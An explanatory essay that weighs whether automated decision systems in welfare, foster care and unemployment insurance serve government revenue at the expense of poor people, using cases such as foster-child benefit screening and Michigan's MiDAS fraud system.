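# Automated decision systems in health and social services, and whether they serve revenue over the poor

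## What the claim says and what could prove or disprove it

An automated decision system is software that makes or influences a decision about a person. It may use a fixed formula that a clerk could work out on paper, or a model trained on thousands of past cases. In health care and social services, these systems do three jobs. Some allocate care, for instance by setting how many hours a week an aide will visit a disabled person at home. Others calculate benefits and start, change or stop payments. The rest select people for closer attention, such as patients to offer extra help, claimants to investigate for fraud, or families for a child-protection worker to visit.

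Critics charge that automated decision systems bring in or save money at the expense of poor people. This combines two claims, that the systems serve revenue and that poor people bear the loss, and either can be true without the other. US officials estimate that 68.9 percent of the spending in one grant programme for theatres and other venues that closed in the pandemic was improper, according to *Improper Payments* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Software that recovered some of that money would benefit the treasury without taking anything from the poor. Conversely, a county may gain no money from scoring reports of child abuse and still send its investigators mostly to poor families, because its data come from public programmes that richer families seldom use.

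The claim that a system serves revenue would be false if nobody bought it to save or make money and it did neither for its owner. The claim that it does so over the poor would be false if its errors affected people of all incomes equally, or if poor people gained more from faster and fuller payments than they lost through mistakes.

### Whose money

"Money" here covers several things, which affect software differently. An agency can collect revenue, for example by claiming federal aid in a client's name, or avoid spending by refusing or ending a claim. A contractor earns a fee for building or running the system. A private insurer that receives a fixed sum for each member keeps whatever it does not spend on care as profit.

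An agency that receives a federal payment for each person it finds disabled or eligible has reason to find more of them, while an agency that pays benefits out of its own budget has reason to find fewer. A state may also administer a benefit that the federal government pays for, in which case the body that runs the system is not the one that saves money. A claim that a system "serves revenue" therefore needs to specify whose revenue it serves and what that body would want the software to do.

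### An invented city

Suppose a city pays a rent allowance of $3,000 a year to 10,000 households, half of them in the poorer north and half in the south. In each half, 100 households receive the allowance without qualifying for it. The city cannot tell which ones, so it buys software to predict which households they are.

The software is trained to predict something on record, in this case which households past inspectors ordered to repay. That is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. The inspectors checked 1,500 households in the north and 500 in the south. Two percent of households in both regions had broken the rules, so the inspectors caught 30 in the north and 10 in the south. If the software treats every unchecked household as honest, it will wrongly learn that northern households are three times as risky.

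The software now flags 500 households, 375 of them in the north. Of the 500, 100 do not qualify. The other 400 are false positives, households that qualify but are flagged anyway. The error rate is about 4 percent when measured against the 9,800 households that qualify, but 80 percent when measured against the households flagged. If the city stops all 500 allowances, it saves $1.5 million a year, $1.2 million of which should have gone to tenants who qualify.

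Suppose too that the vendor works for a contingency fee, which rises with the money it brings in or saves. It would earn $300,000 if paid 20 percent of every allowance stopped, but $60,000 if paid 20 percent of confirmed overpayments only. The $240,000 difference comes from false positives. A contractor for juvenile courts in Ohio had a similar rate, taking 22 percent of the money it helped recover, as Daniel Hatcher recounts in a chapter of Rosser's *Holes in the Safety Net* (2019).

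The usual safeguard is human review, which requires a person to confirm the system's output before it takes effect. The city could truthfully say that a human makes the final decision however little time that person has for each file. But a caseworker with an hour per file might catch 350 of the 400 mistakes, leaving 50 households to lose their allowance wrongly, while one with two minutes per file might catch 10, leaving 390.

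### Four explanations for one result

The poorer half of the city gets three quarters of the flags, and the city saves money. At least four explanations fit.

One version of the claim is deliberate targeting, in which officials or firms choose a system because it will take from, or deny, a particular group. For example, a mayor might buy software to get northern tenants off an allowance. If so, we would expect to find memos or testimony in which officials name the group, or foresee its losses and welcome them.

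Or perhaps nobody was thinking about the north. In that case, the city's budget already counted on the software to recover or save $1.5 million, its savings target. Staff lowered the score needed for a flag until the flags added up to that sum, and the flags fell more heavily on the north because tenants there rarely appeal. This is an incentive-shaped objective, meaning that the system's goal or settings follow the money its owner gains or saves, whether or not anyone wishes harm. We would expect the settings to change when the financial incentive changes, with a higher savings target producing more flags.

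A design defect is an error in data, code or specification that defeats the owner's stated purpose. Suppose a program reads two weeks' wages as one week's, doubling the apparent income of hourly workers, who live mostly in the north. Fixing the error should shrink the regional gap, and an owner who was sincere about the stated purpose should want it fixed.

The remaining possible explanation is structural bias, in which data or rules that reflect existing inequality produce unequal results without anyone intending them. The inspectors' old habit of checking the north is enough to cause this. If structural bias is the cause, the gap should persist even when the software works as designed and has no savings target behind it, and it should be traceable to the old records.

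Defects and financial incentives mix in practice. An error that happens to save the system's owner money can last for years because nobody has a reason to look for it.

### The critics

Hatcher, a law professor, makes the most direct case for the money half of the claim. In his chapter in Rosser, he argues that American states put their short-term finances ahead of the people they serve and hire private firms to help. His main concern is revenue, such as the benefits that agencies claim for foster children and then keep. He writes that states run by either party have faced weak economies and voters hostile to general taxes, so they look for money elsewhere. This explanation rests on financial incentives and doesn't require hatred of the poor. It also barely depends on software, since an agency could keep a child's benefits using paper forms, though data mining helps it find the children who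 will bring in the most money.

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, starts from the other half of the claim. Her book *Automating Inequality* (2018) covers three American systems: automated eligibility for welfare in Indiana, a scheme in Los Angeles that ranks homeless people for scarce housing, and a score for child-abuse reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The cases "ramp up in difficulty", she said in Adler-Bell's interview *The High-Tech Poorhouse* (2018). Readers find it easy to condemn Indiana's system, and she chose the other two because their designers meant well.

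Of the three systems, Indiana's comes closest to one built for savings. Eubanks's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* (Scientific American, 2018) describes the $1.16 billion contract that Governor Mitch Daniels signed with IBM and other companies to automate and privatize eligibility decisions. He promised $500 million in lower administrative costs over ten years and another $500 million from finding fraud and ineligible claimants. The new system treated a forgotten signature or a software fault as a possible crime. Over three years the state issued a million denials, 54 percent, or roughly 350,000, more than in the previous three years. Some of the increase probably reflects the recession that began in late 2007, which would have led more people to apply, and the count does not separate people who qualified from people who did not. Daniels cancelled the contract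 in 2009. Even in this case, Eubanks declined to say what was "in his soul" when Adler-Bell pressed her on the governor's motives.

"I think intent is much less important than impact," Eubanks wrote in an online discussion with Davidow and McCorduck, *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (2018). In her view, a nominally neutral tool makes inequality worse when officials use it in an unequal society. She told Adler-Bell that welfare offices adopted computers in the early 1970s as part of a backlash against court victories for welfare recipients, and that the share of poor Americans on cash assistance fell from almost 50 percent around 1973 to under 10 percent by 2018. The timing fits, but legislators also rewrote the eligibility rules in those decades, most drastically in 1996, so computers alone cannot explain the fall. Her argument is mostly about who gets hurt, so one could accept all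 of it about Los Angeles and Allegheny County and still doubt that either system exists to raise or save money.

Philip Alston comes closest to asserting both halves of the claim. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019), which he wrote as the United Nations' special rapporteur (an independent expert) on extreme poverty, draws on some 60 submissions to describe a "digital welfare state" that uses data to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". He writes that digitization has often accompanied deep cuts to welfare budgets and a narrower pool of recipients. This is a correlation, and on motive he warns only of the "potential" for deliberate targeting of the poor. The UN's announcement of the report, reproduced by Statewatch (2019), attributes a blunter statement to him, that "all too often the real motives" are to slash spending, set up surveillance and generate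 private profit. Alston expected readers to call the report one-sided, and argued in its defence that the technology already had plenty of advocates.

Some of Alston's examples look more like incompetence than intent. By late 2015, Ontario had spent 290 million Canadian dollars on a benefits system. The province's auditor found 1,132 eligibility and payment errors in it, involving about 140 million dollars. Alston adds that caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get clients treated fairly.

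Alston had warned of a "digital welfare dystopia". His successor, De Schutter (2025), sounds less tentative in *Far-right populism and the future of social protection*, where he says of that dystopia, "This is it." One of his examples is the French family-benefits agency, whose algorithms helped choose households to investigate. Single parents made up 16 percent of beneficiaries and 36 percent of investigations. Any of the four explanations could produce this large gap, and so could a fifth, that single parents' claims contain more errors because the rules for them are harder to follow.

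### The case for checking

Defenders of these systems first point to the scale of improper payments. GAO estimates that US federal agencies made about $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, of which $153 billion were overpayments and $10 billion underpayments. The estimated rate of improper payments was 6.1 percent in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, 10.9 percent in food assistance and 14.9 percent in unemployment insurance. The rate can be far higher in emergency programmes. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, cites 36 percent for special pandemic unemployment aid and argues for more matching of government data. Alston himself accepts that fraud and error can involve very large sums, though he thinks governments often overstate them.

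However, "improper" payments include honest mistakes and payments that lack paperwork. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, warns in *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* (2026) that the possible savings are only a fraction of the total. About half of the total comes from Medicaid and from Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people, which both mostly pay hospitals, doctors and insurers. The headline figure is therefore a good reason to check payments, but a weaker reason to check poor people in particular.

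There is also an argument from the interests of the poor. *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (Rachidi, 2026) says that improper payments affect low-income households most. It defends a new rule for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme once known as food stamps. The federal government has paid the full cost of the benefits, but from October 2027 states that make too many payment errors will pay a share, according to *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026). Most states with an error rate of 6 percent or more will owe 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost, and several are buying AI tools to find mistakes first, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026).

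The aim is respectable, since the error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments. But the main rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away, who are covered by a separate measure. A state could therefore improve its score and save money while refusing food aid to families who should get it, even if no official intended that. So far there is an incentive but no proof of harm. Blake reports that Nevada says its tool has led to no wrongful denials or delays. Michigan says its caseworkers remain responsible for every decision, but it has not disclosed how often its tool flags a case wrongly.

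Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) offer a different defence in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, arguing that software can make discrimination easier to prove. People who discriminate can lie about it, or may not know they are doing it, but an investigator can run experiments on a program that nobody could run on a manager. They separate the "screener", which scores each person, from the "trainer", which builds the screener from past data. People make the important choices in the trainer, and an auditor can trace a gap between groups to the outcome they chose to predict, the inputs they used or the training method. Any remaining gap reflects disadvantage outside the system. In the invented city, an auditor could give a northern household a southern address and see whether the flag disappears, then retrain the software on randomly chosen households and see how much the gap shrinks.

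All this depends on someone having kept the data and design records and letting outsiders use them. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their subject, discrimination law, is also narrower than the critics' charge, because in the United States it covers traits such as race and sex but mostly not poverty. An audit can establish that a system predicts cost or past repayment orders, but it cannot show why someone chose that outcome, which an investigator would need the budget, the contract and the emails to find out.

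## Foster children scored for benefits that the state then keeps

Public records requests have uncovered some of the contract documents in American foster care. Hatcher has collected documents in which private firms advise states on finding foster children who qualify for federal benefits, or bid to help find them, and the states then kept the money.

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) goes to disabled children from poor families and paid up to $794 a month in 2021. Survivor benefits go to children whose dead parent had paid Social Security taxes, and average about $1,100 a month. About 27,000 foster children, or 5 percent, receive SSI or some form of Social Security, according to *Children in Foster Care and Social Security Administration Benefits*, a report for Congress (Stoltzfus, Davies and Morton, 2021).

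### From case file to state budget

In at least 12 states, foster care agencies have hired consulting firms to search their files for signs that a child has a disability, according to Marshall Project reporting that Stoltzfus and colleagues cite. The firms read health records, caseworkers' notes and school reports. The agency or its contractor then applies for benefits to the Social Security Administration, which decides whether the child qualifies.

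Children rarely receive the money themselves. Social Security appoints a representative payee, who must spend it in the child's interest. Legal guardians and parents with custody come first on its list of preferred payees, and social service agencies come seventh. Even so, child welfare agencies were the payees for 81 percent of the foster children with benefits in November 2020. An agency moves up the list if a court names it the child's guardian. If the court has also ended the parents' rights, Social Security probably gives nobody advance notice that it is appointing the agency as payee.

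As payee, the agency must first use the benefit for the child's "current maintenance", which includes food, housing and clothing. It already pays for these, so it keeps the benefit as repayment. The foster home receives no extra money, and none is saved for the child.

A second federal programme complicates the search. Under Title IV-E of the Social Security Act, the federal government shares the cost of foster care for children from poor homes, but each dollar of a Title IV-E payment reduces the child's SSI by a dollar. Suppose a child's care costs $800 a month and the federal share is half. If the state claims Title IV-E, it gets $400 and the SSI falls to zero. If it pays for the care itself, it can collect $794 in SSI instead. The child gets the same care, but the state is $394 a month better off. An agency that wants the most money therefore has to work out which children to move from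 one programme to the other.

### The contract papers

In mid-2012, the Maryland Department of Human Resources issued a *Small Procurement Solicitation for Consulting Services*. The department wanted a consultant to help it "maximize the utilization" of SSI for foster children, to estimate the effect on state funds and Title IV-E claims, and to run a small trial. The project manager worked in the department's revenue office.

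In February 2013 MAXIMUS, a company that runs public programmes for governments, gave Maryland an assessment that called foster children a "revenue generating mechanism", as Hatcher reports in his chapter in Rosser. The company would look for "children with identifiable physical or mental disabilities", according to a passage quoted in the Badger Institute's *Private contractors help states grab more U.S. dollars*. The assessment probably came from the 2012 solicitation. If so, Maryland paid a fixed fee that did not depend on how many children MAXIMUS found, under rules for purchases expected to cost $25,000 or less. The firm could still hope that a promising assessment would lead to a bigger contract.

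MAXIMUS had also bid for work in Iowa in February 2009, with a price list of "anticipated units" and "unit costs". Hatcher objects that the units were children. Government buyers price all sorts of things by the unit, as Maryland did when it asked for a "firm fixed unit price" for its assessment, so the cold wording is weak evidence of anyone's attitude. Iowa's purpose is more telling, because according to Hatcher the state hired MAXIMUS to help increase the number of foster children found to be disabled, and put their benefits into general revenue. If each unit was a child, the firm would earn more by processing more children, whatever their benefits were worth.

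In September 2012 Public Consulting Group (PCG), another contractor, gave Florida an assessment that described using "predictive analytics" and "data mining techniques" to "score" and "triage" foster children, so that software would help decide whose application to work on first. Hatcher says that contract documents of this kind rank children by how much money they might bring in and how soon, rather than by what they need. He does not report which facts went into PCG's score, how much each counted or how often the score was wrong. The score could have come from a trained model or from little more than a checklist of diagnoses. The assessment also does not prove that Florida followed PCG's advice.

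PCG wanted to raise Florida's "penetration rate", the share of foster children receiving SSI, to 20 percent, which it called the national best practice. It forecast that this would add about 2,538 children and $21 million a year in state revenue, or roughly $8,270 per child. The maximum federal SSI payment in 2012 was $698 a month, or $8,376 a year, so the state would keep almost all of the money. The target also looks high compared with the 5 percent of foster children who received any SSI or Social Security in 2019. Either most states were failing to identify a great many disabled children, or the target gave Florida a reason to apply the disability label too broadly.

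Hatcher (2016) makes a stronger claim about the contractors' interest in *The Poverty Industry*, writing that they "take a cut" of the money. Nothing he quotes from the Maryland, Iowa and Florida papers shows a contingency fee, though his claim may be true of other contracts. PCG did have a contingency fee in New Jersey, where it helped the state claim federal Medicaid money for disabled schoolchildren. A 2017 federal audit concluded that more than $300 million of those claims were unallowable.

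### The agencies' defence

Agencies say that they spend the benefits much as a parent would, on a child's food and housing. They also warn that they might stop screening if they could not use the money, and disabled children would then get nothing. This argument is serious because SSI usually brings Medicaid with it, and a child who goes home at ten can keep both. The Congressional Research Service (2008) also recorded a concern that a child whose SSI was saved would soon have too much money to qualify.

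That last problem has become easier to solve. The asset limit is $2,000, but since 2014 disabled children have been able to save in special accounts that don't count towards it.

On the first point, Hatcher replies that the state already owes these children their care. When a relative receives the benefit, the household has more to spend, but an agency only replaces money it had to spend anyway. His example is Alex, who entered care in Maryland at twelve and moved at least twenty times in six years. After his father died, the agency applied for survivor benefits without telling Alex and took every payment. Hatcher adds that agencies do not end up richer, because the money goes to the state's general budget or the state cuts their funding by the same amount.

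The argument for screening is stronger, but only for children whose benefits are worth money to the state. Stoltzfus and colleagues point out that agencies have less reason to seek SSI for teenagers whose Title IV-E payments would cancel it, although those teenagers may badly need it once they leave care. Social Security had to create a procedure that lets them apply up to 180 days before they turn 18.

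### What Keffeler decided

The agencies' legal defence rests largely on *Washington State Department of Social and Health Services v. Guardianship Estate of Keffeler*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision. Federal law bars creditors from seizing Social Security benefits through legal process, and the challengers argued that Washington State broke this rule when it used foster children's benefits to repay itself. The Court held that the ban did not apply because the children owed the state no debt for their care, so the state was not acting as a creditor.

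This reasoning clears the state of seizing the money, but it also supports Hatcher's point that foster children owe nothing for their care. The Court acknowledged that it was leaving several other possible challenges undecided. Hatcher's main challenge is that the payee's duty of trust requires it to consider what each child needs, and that an agency that routinely takes every cheque has not done so. Lower courts have also disagreed about whether the Constitution requires the agency to tell a child that it has become the payee.

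"The law allows it" fairly summarizes Social Security's reimbursement policy and the ruling on creditors, but it is less certain that the law allows an agency to take all of a child's benefits without considering the child's circumstances.

### How much money, and who has stopped

In fiscal year 2018, 38 states and the District of Columbia had about $179 million of these benefits available to offset the cost of care. Eight other states could not give a figure, so the full amount was probably higher.

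In 2018 Maryland passed the first law to protect some of the money. The agency must save at least 40 percent of a child's benefits from age 14, 80 percent from 16 and all of them from 18. Other states and cities followed after journalists at NPR and the Marshall Project investigated the practice in 2021. But by December 2025 only 11 states had policies against taking survivor benefits, according to ACF (2025), the federal agency that oversees child welfare. Its head, Alex Adams, urged the governors of the other 39 in a letter to end what he calls the "orphan tax". By July 2026, 30 states had ended or "substantially reformed" the practice, according to OFA Peer TA's *30 States Have Ended the “Orphan Tax”* (2026), and by 16 November HHS (2026), ACF's parent department, put the number that had ended it at 41.

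Some of these changes are recent or partial. West Virginia will stop taking foster children's survivor benefits on 1 January 2027 (Peterson, *West Virginia will stop intercepting survivors’ benefits from foster kids*, 2026). Michigan has had to save part of the benefits since October 2026, but advocates want it to save them all. Maryland still takes survivor benefits despite its early law (The Baltimore Focal, *Federal Officials Press Maryland to End 'Orphan Tax'*, 2026).

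The bigger gap is SSI, which the federal campaign does not cover. Michigan Public's *Trump administration tells states to end 'orphan tax' on foster kids* (2026) reports Adams's estimate that survivor benefits total only about $34 million a year nationwide. That figure may be low, because at $1,100 a month it would cover about 2,600 children. In November 2020, agencies were collecting Social Security but not SSI for roughly 8,500 children, though some of them qualified through a parent's disability or retirement rather than a death. Even so, about half of the children whose benefits went to agencies received only SSI. Returning SSI to foster children would probably require Congress to act. The Florida forecast concerned SSI, so a state can be among the 41 and still do what PCG proposed.

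### The score and the rule

The papers prove an intention to raise revenue. Maryland stated that aim in writing and gave the job to its revenue office. The papers do not show that anyone wanted foster children to be worse off. Maryland described SSI as a source of funding for children's services, and its officials may have thought of the money as coming from Washington rather than from the children. This looks more like an openly pursued objective shaped by financial incentives than deliberate targeting. But it comes close to deliberate targeting, because the states sought out disabled and orphaned children in order to collect their benefits. As payees, the states knew where each cheque went, so they could hardly claim to be unaware of the result.

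Most of the harm comes from the rule that lets the state keep the money. Justin Kasieta's survivor benefits had helped support his family for two years before he entered foster care in Michigan. *Michigan under pressure to end ‘orphan tax’ on benefits for foster youth* (Mencarini, 2026) reports that the state then took about $18,000 over three years. His benefits were already being paid, so the state didn't need data mining to find them. Under a different rule, PCG's score could have helped 2,538 disabled children build savings. Its mistakes would also have done less damage than a fraud flag does, because wrongly scoring a child as disabled would mostly result in a failed application by the state.

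The search itself can still do harm. Stoltzfus and colleagues report that one contractor looked into whether the state could replace parents, grandparents and other guardians who were already managing a foster child's benefits. The state would then take, as repayment, money that a relative could have spent on the child. If a contractor ranks children by expected revenue, those with small or difficult claims wait longest, even in a state that saves the money for them.

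### A score that set foster parents' pay

In Wisconsin, money distorted the score itself. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) describe a two-year study of a private non-profit agency that provides foster care services for the state, based on observations of 80 staff meetings and interviews with 20 employees. The score they studied is used after a child has entered the system, unlike the scores some counties give to reports of child abuse.

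The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) questionnaire has 104 items, which caseworkers fill in with help from foster parents. Its designers meant it to help staff discuss a child's needs and plan care. The state later also used the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster home and set foster parents' pay, which was higher for children with more serious needs.

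Staff and foster parents soon learned to push the scores up. Caseworkers told the researchers that the basic rate was too low and good homes were scarce, so a higher score could keep a child from moving again. One consultant described a child who became severely ill around the holidays each year, when a foster parent had to give up work to care for the child. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the score in advance. Other foster parents treated the work as a business. A supervisor said some who had received $1,500 for one child demanded the same for the next.

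The inflated answers also affected the other recommendations, so children were sent to services they did not need. Staff repeated the assessment every six months, and if they scored honestly when a child had improved, the foster parents' pay fell. One supervisor said that devoted foster parents were getting half as much as others who put in no effort.

Saxena and Guha studied a single agency and did not measure how far the scores rose. But the caseworkers there inflated scores to get more money out of the state, often for the child's sake, which is the opposite of the pressure Hatcher describes. They could do this because they supplied the answers. A CANS score was used directly to calculate pay, whereas an SSI application has to pass Social Security's own disability review.

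## Michigan's automated accusations of unemployment fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used a form to reclaim benefits. Recipients who ticked the wrong box or never replied could owe the state five times what they had received.

The software behind the form was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched in October 2013. Until August 2015, it could take a fraud case from first suspicion to the seizure of a tax refund without an employee opening the file. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, one of several lawsuits that followed, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed if-then rules that the agency controlled.

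### From mismatch to penalty

A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS compared benefits from the past six years with the wages employers had reported and found a mismatch. Judge Alice Batchelder describes the process in her partial dissent from the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The wage figures covered a quarter, but a person's right to benefits depends on what they earned each week. MiDAS therefore divided the quarter's wages by 13 and treated the result as the person's pay for each week.

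MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information, but answering "no" made no difference. The outcome depended on the next question, why they believed they were entitled to benefits. It had eight possible answers, none of which was that they had qualified for the money. Choosing "I needed the money", or saying that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, led to a finding of fraud. Four other answers, such as not understanding how to report earnings, led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

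The system also treated a failure to reply as fraud, after 10 days for people who dealt with the agency online and 14 for those who used paper. This put the burden of proof on the accused, as Australia's Robodebt scheme later did. Federal investigators found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from a failure to reply, unsurprisingly, since the form did not contain the word "fraud" and many recipients had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier. Letters went to old addresses, and thousands were returned. Emails told people only to check their online accounts.

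Suppose a warehouse worker is unemployed for the first five weeks of the year and draws $300 a week in benefits. She then works for eight weeks at $975 a week, and her employer reports $7,800 for the quarter. She has done nothing wrong, but MiDAS spreads the $7,800 over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have earned $600 a week while she was claiming, enough in this example to rule out any benefit. Two years later, a questionnaire appears in an online account she no longer uses. When she doesn't reply within ten days, MiDAS records a fraud.

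State law set the penalty at twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times for amounts of $500 or more. She therefore owes the $1,500, a $6,000 penalty, and interest at 1 percent a month. If she does not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sends a demand, then intercepts her tax refunds, and the agency can then take part of her wages. Stephen Geskey, a senior official at the agency, said no other state had so high a penalty. Most charged 10 to 15 percent of the benefits.

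Khadija Cole's case was similar. The agency claimed in its notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in 2014, and demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay $18,824 in penalties. Cole says she never saw the questionnaire. She later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency while going through bankruptcy, so her case does not prove that the system accused an innocent person, but it does show how the agency arrived at the sum it demanded.

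Employees could also decide cases, but they applied the same logic trees. The computer records mark automatic steps with the word "batch". In one case, that word appears beside decisions made seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but an agency witness testified that an examiner had made them. Whether an employee or the computer decided a case, the rules did not establish whether the person had meant to deceive anyone, which separates fraud from a mistake.

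### Where the 93 percent comes from

Late in 2016 the agency rechecked 22,427 of the computer's fraud findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Batchelder credits this review to the state's Auditor General and adds that the figure has since been questioned. But Gielczyk (2019), in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a budget brief for the Michigan House, attributes both the review and the 93 percent figure to the unemployment agency itself.

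In February 2016, auditors reported that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The implied reversal rate of 92 percent applies only to appealed findings, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

The agency's final count is more useful, because it covers every unappealed fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

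| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. The 93 percent figure therefore fairly describes the first batch but is too high for the whole. If that batch consisted entirely of cases decided by computer, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the other 17,800 or so computer-decided cases. The reversal rate was roughly half as high when an investigator was involved, but more than two in five of those accusations were still wrong.

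The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. This is hard to check because many of the cases relied on averaged wages. Among the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement, 72 percent rested on averaging, a practice that the US Department of Labor had disallowed, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency dropped those cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. The review therefore establishes that about 44,000 fraud findings were wrong, but not how many of the people accused had claimed correctly.

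Most of them had probably not paid much by then. The agency owed refunds in only 13 percent of those 6,872 cases, and its refunds across the whole review totaled $20.8 million. But a debt can do harm before anyone collects it. Three of the four people still suing in the Sixth Circuit had gone bankrupt, and one of them, Patti Jo Cahoo, said she found a $34,475 debt to the agency on her credit report.

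### The penalty account

Penalties and interest went into the Penalty and Interest Account of the state's Contingent Fund, which the unemployment agency administers. The account also takes penalties from employers who pay their unemployment taxes late, so its growth is not a measure of what claimants paid. Gielczyk gives the yearly figures, here in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Balance at year end |
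|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2011–12 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 2012–13 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2013–14 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2014–15 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2015–16 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2016–17 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |
| 2017–18 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 160.1 |

MiDAS started at the beginning of the 2013–14 fiscal year. Revenue had already risen 44 percent the year before, and the balance was growing partly because the agency was spending so little of it. Batchelder writes that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it was using MiDAS. If she means this account, the figure is too high, because the balance rose only about $75 million in the two years that the computer was deciding fraud cases.

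Even so, the account received about $58 million more over the next three years than it would have if revenue had stayed at its 2012–13 level. Some of the extra money came from employers and some from people who had committed fraud. Gielczyk says the share from people wrongly accused is unknown.

Until 2015 the state could use the account only to run the unemployment agency. As the balance grew, legislators allowed it to pay for the agency's parent department too, including job training. They put $15.6 million into a skilled-trades programme in 2015–16 and moved $10 million into the state's general fund the next year. In 2017–18, penalty money replaced $14.5 million of general funds that had paid for training and employment programmes, so the penalties were covering a small part of Michigan's ordinary budget. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, warned that using the account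 for training created a bad incentive.

### Was revenue the reason?

The designers of MiDAS could not have been trying to pay for job training, because the law did not allow it until nearly two years after the system started. They might have wanted money for the agency itself, although federal funds covered most of its running costs and the agency spent only about $1.1 million from the account in each of the system's first two years.

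The best evidence of what the agency wanted is the advice it bought from CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm that later helped manage the project. According to the district court, CSG said that staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the result was too harsh on claimants, and it urged the agency to change that culture. CSG recommended averaging wages when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, and reducing the number of questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud.

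CSG also recommended that the form make clear that it concerned fraud and state how much money was at stake, and that an examiner review the computer's recommendation. An examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval, so even this safeguard made it easier to accept the recommendation than to reject it. The agency left the clearer wording out of its new form and let the computer decide alone. It plainly wanted more findings of fraud, but the district court did not say, in its account of the contracts and the advice, that the agency wanted them for the penalties.

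Some critics still see a financial motive. David Blanchard, a lawyer for claimants, called it "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless" in a Guardian article copied by the AI Incident Database. Steve Gray, an advocate who helped expose the false accusations and became the agency's director in 2019, told the news site Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people receiving benefits "was baked into the system". That share fell from 40 percent to 27 percent by 2019, but the governor had signed laws restricting eligibility two years before MiDAS started, so the software cannot have caused all of the fall. Unemployment insurance covers people who have lost jobs at many levels of pay, and the agency's published results do not break down the accused by income, so it is unclear how many of them were poor.

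Defects explain much of what went wrong. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reprints a report on state records that point to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system, which often led it to accuse people on incomplete information. But someone chose the rule that treated silence as fraud. Batchelder writes that the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, disregarded internal warnings and refused Geskey's advice to abolish the logic trees. She also writes that the agency removed judges from fraud appeals after they objected to its contacting them privately about cases. No jury had tested these allegations, and at that stage the law required judges to view the facts in the claimants' favour. If the allegations are true, the most likely explanation is that the agency was keen to find fraud and had no financial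 reason to look for its own mistakes.

### The defence and the lawsuits

The state's main legal defence was that people could appeal. Grant Bauserman's case shows the weakness of this argument. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while the dispute was still open. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible for benefits all along, and it later returned his money.

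Bauserman sued that month. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline ran from the seizure of a person's money, which preserved his claim but excluded a fellow plaintiff who had filed too late. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the court's seven justices held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless another adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept an older, case-by-case test and refused damages here.

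The state settled for $20 million that October. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval in January 2024 and called it a "100 percent settlement or better" for those who qualified. According to Bridge Michigan, just over 3,000 people qualified, a small fraction of those whose fraud findings the agency had reversed. Most of the others had lost no money or fell outside the court's limits.

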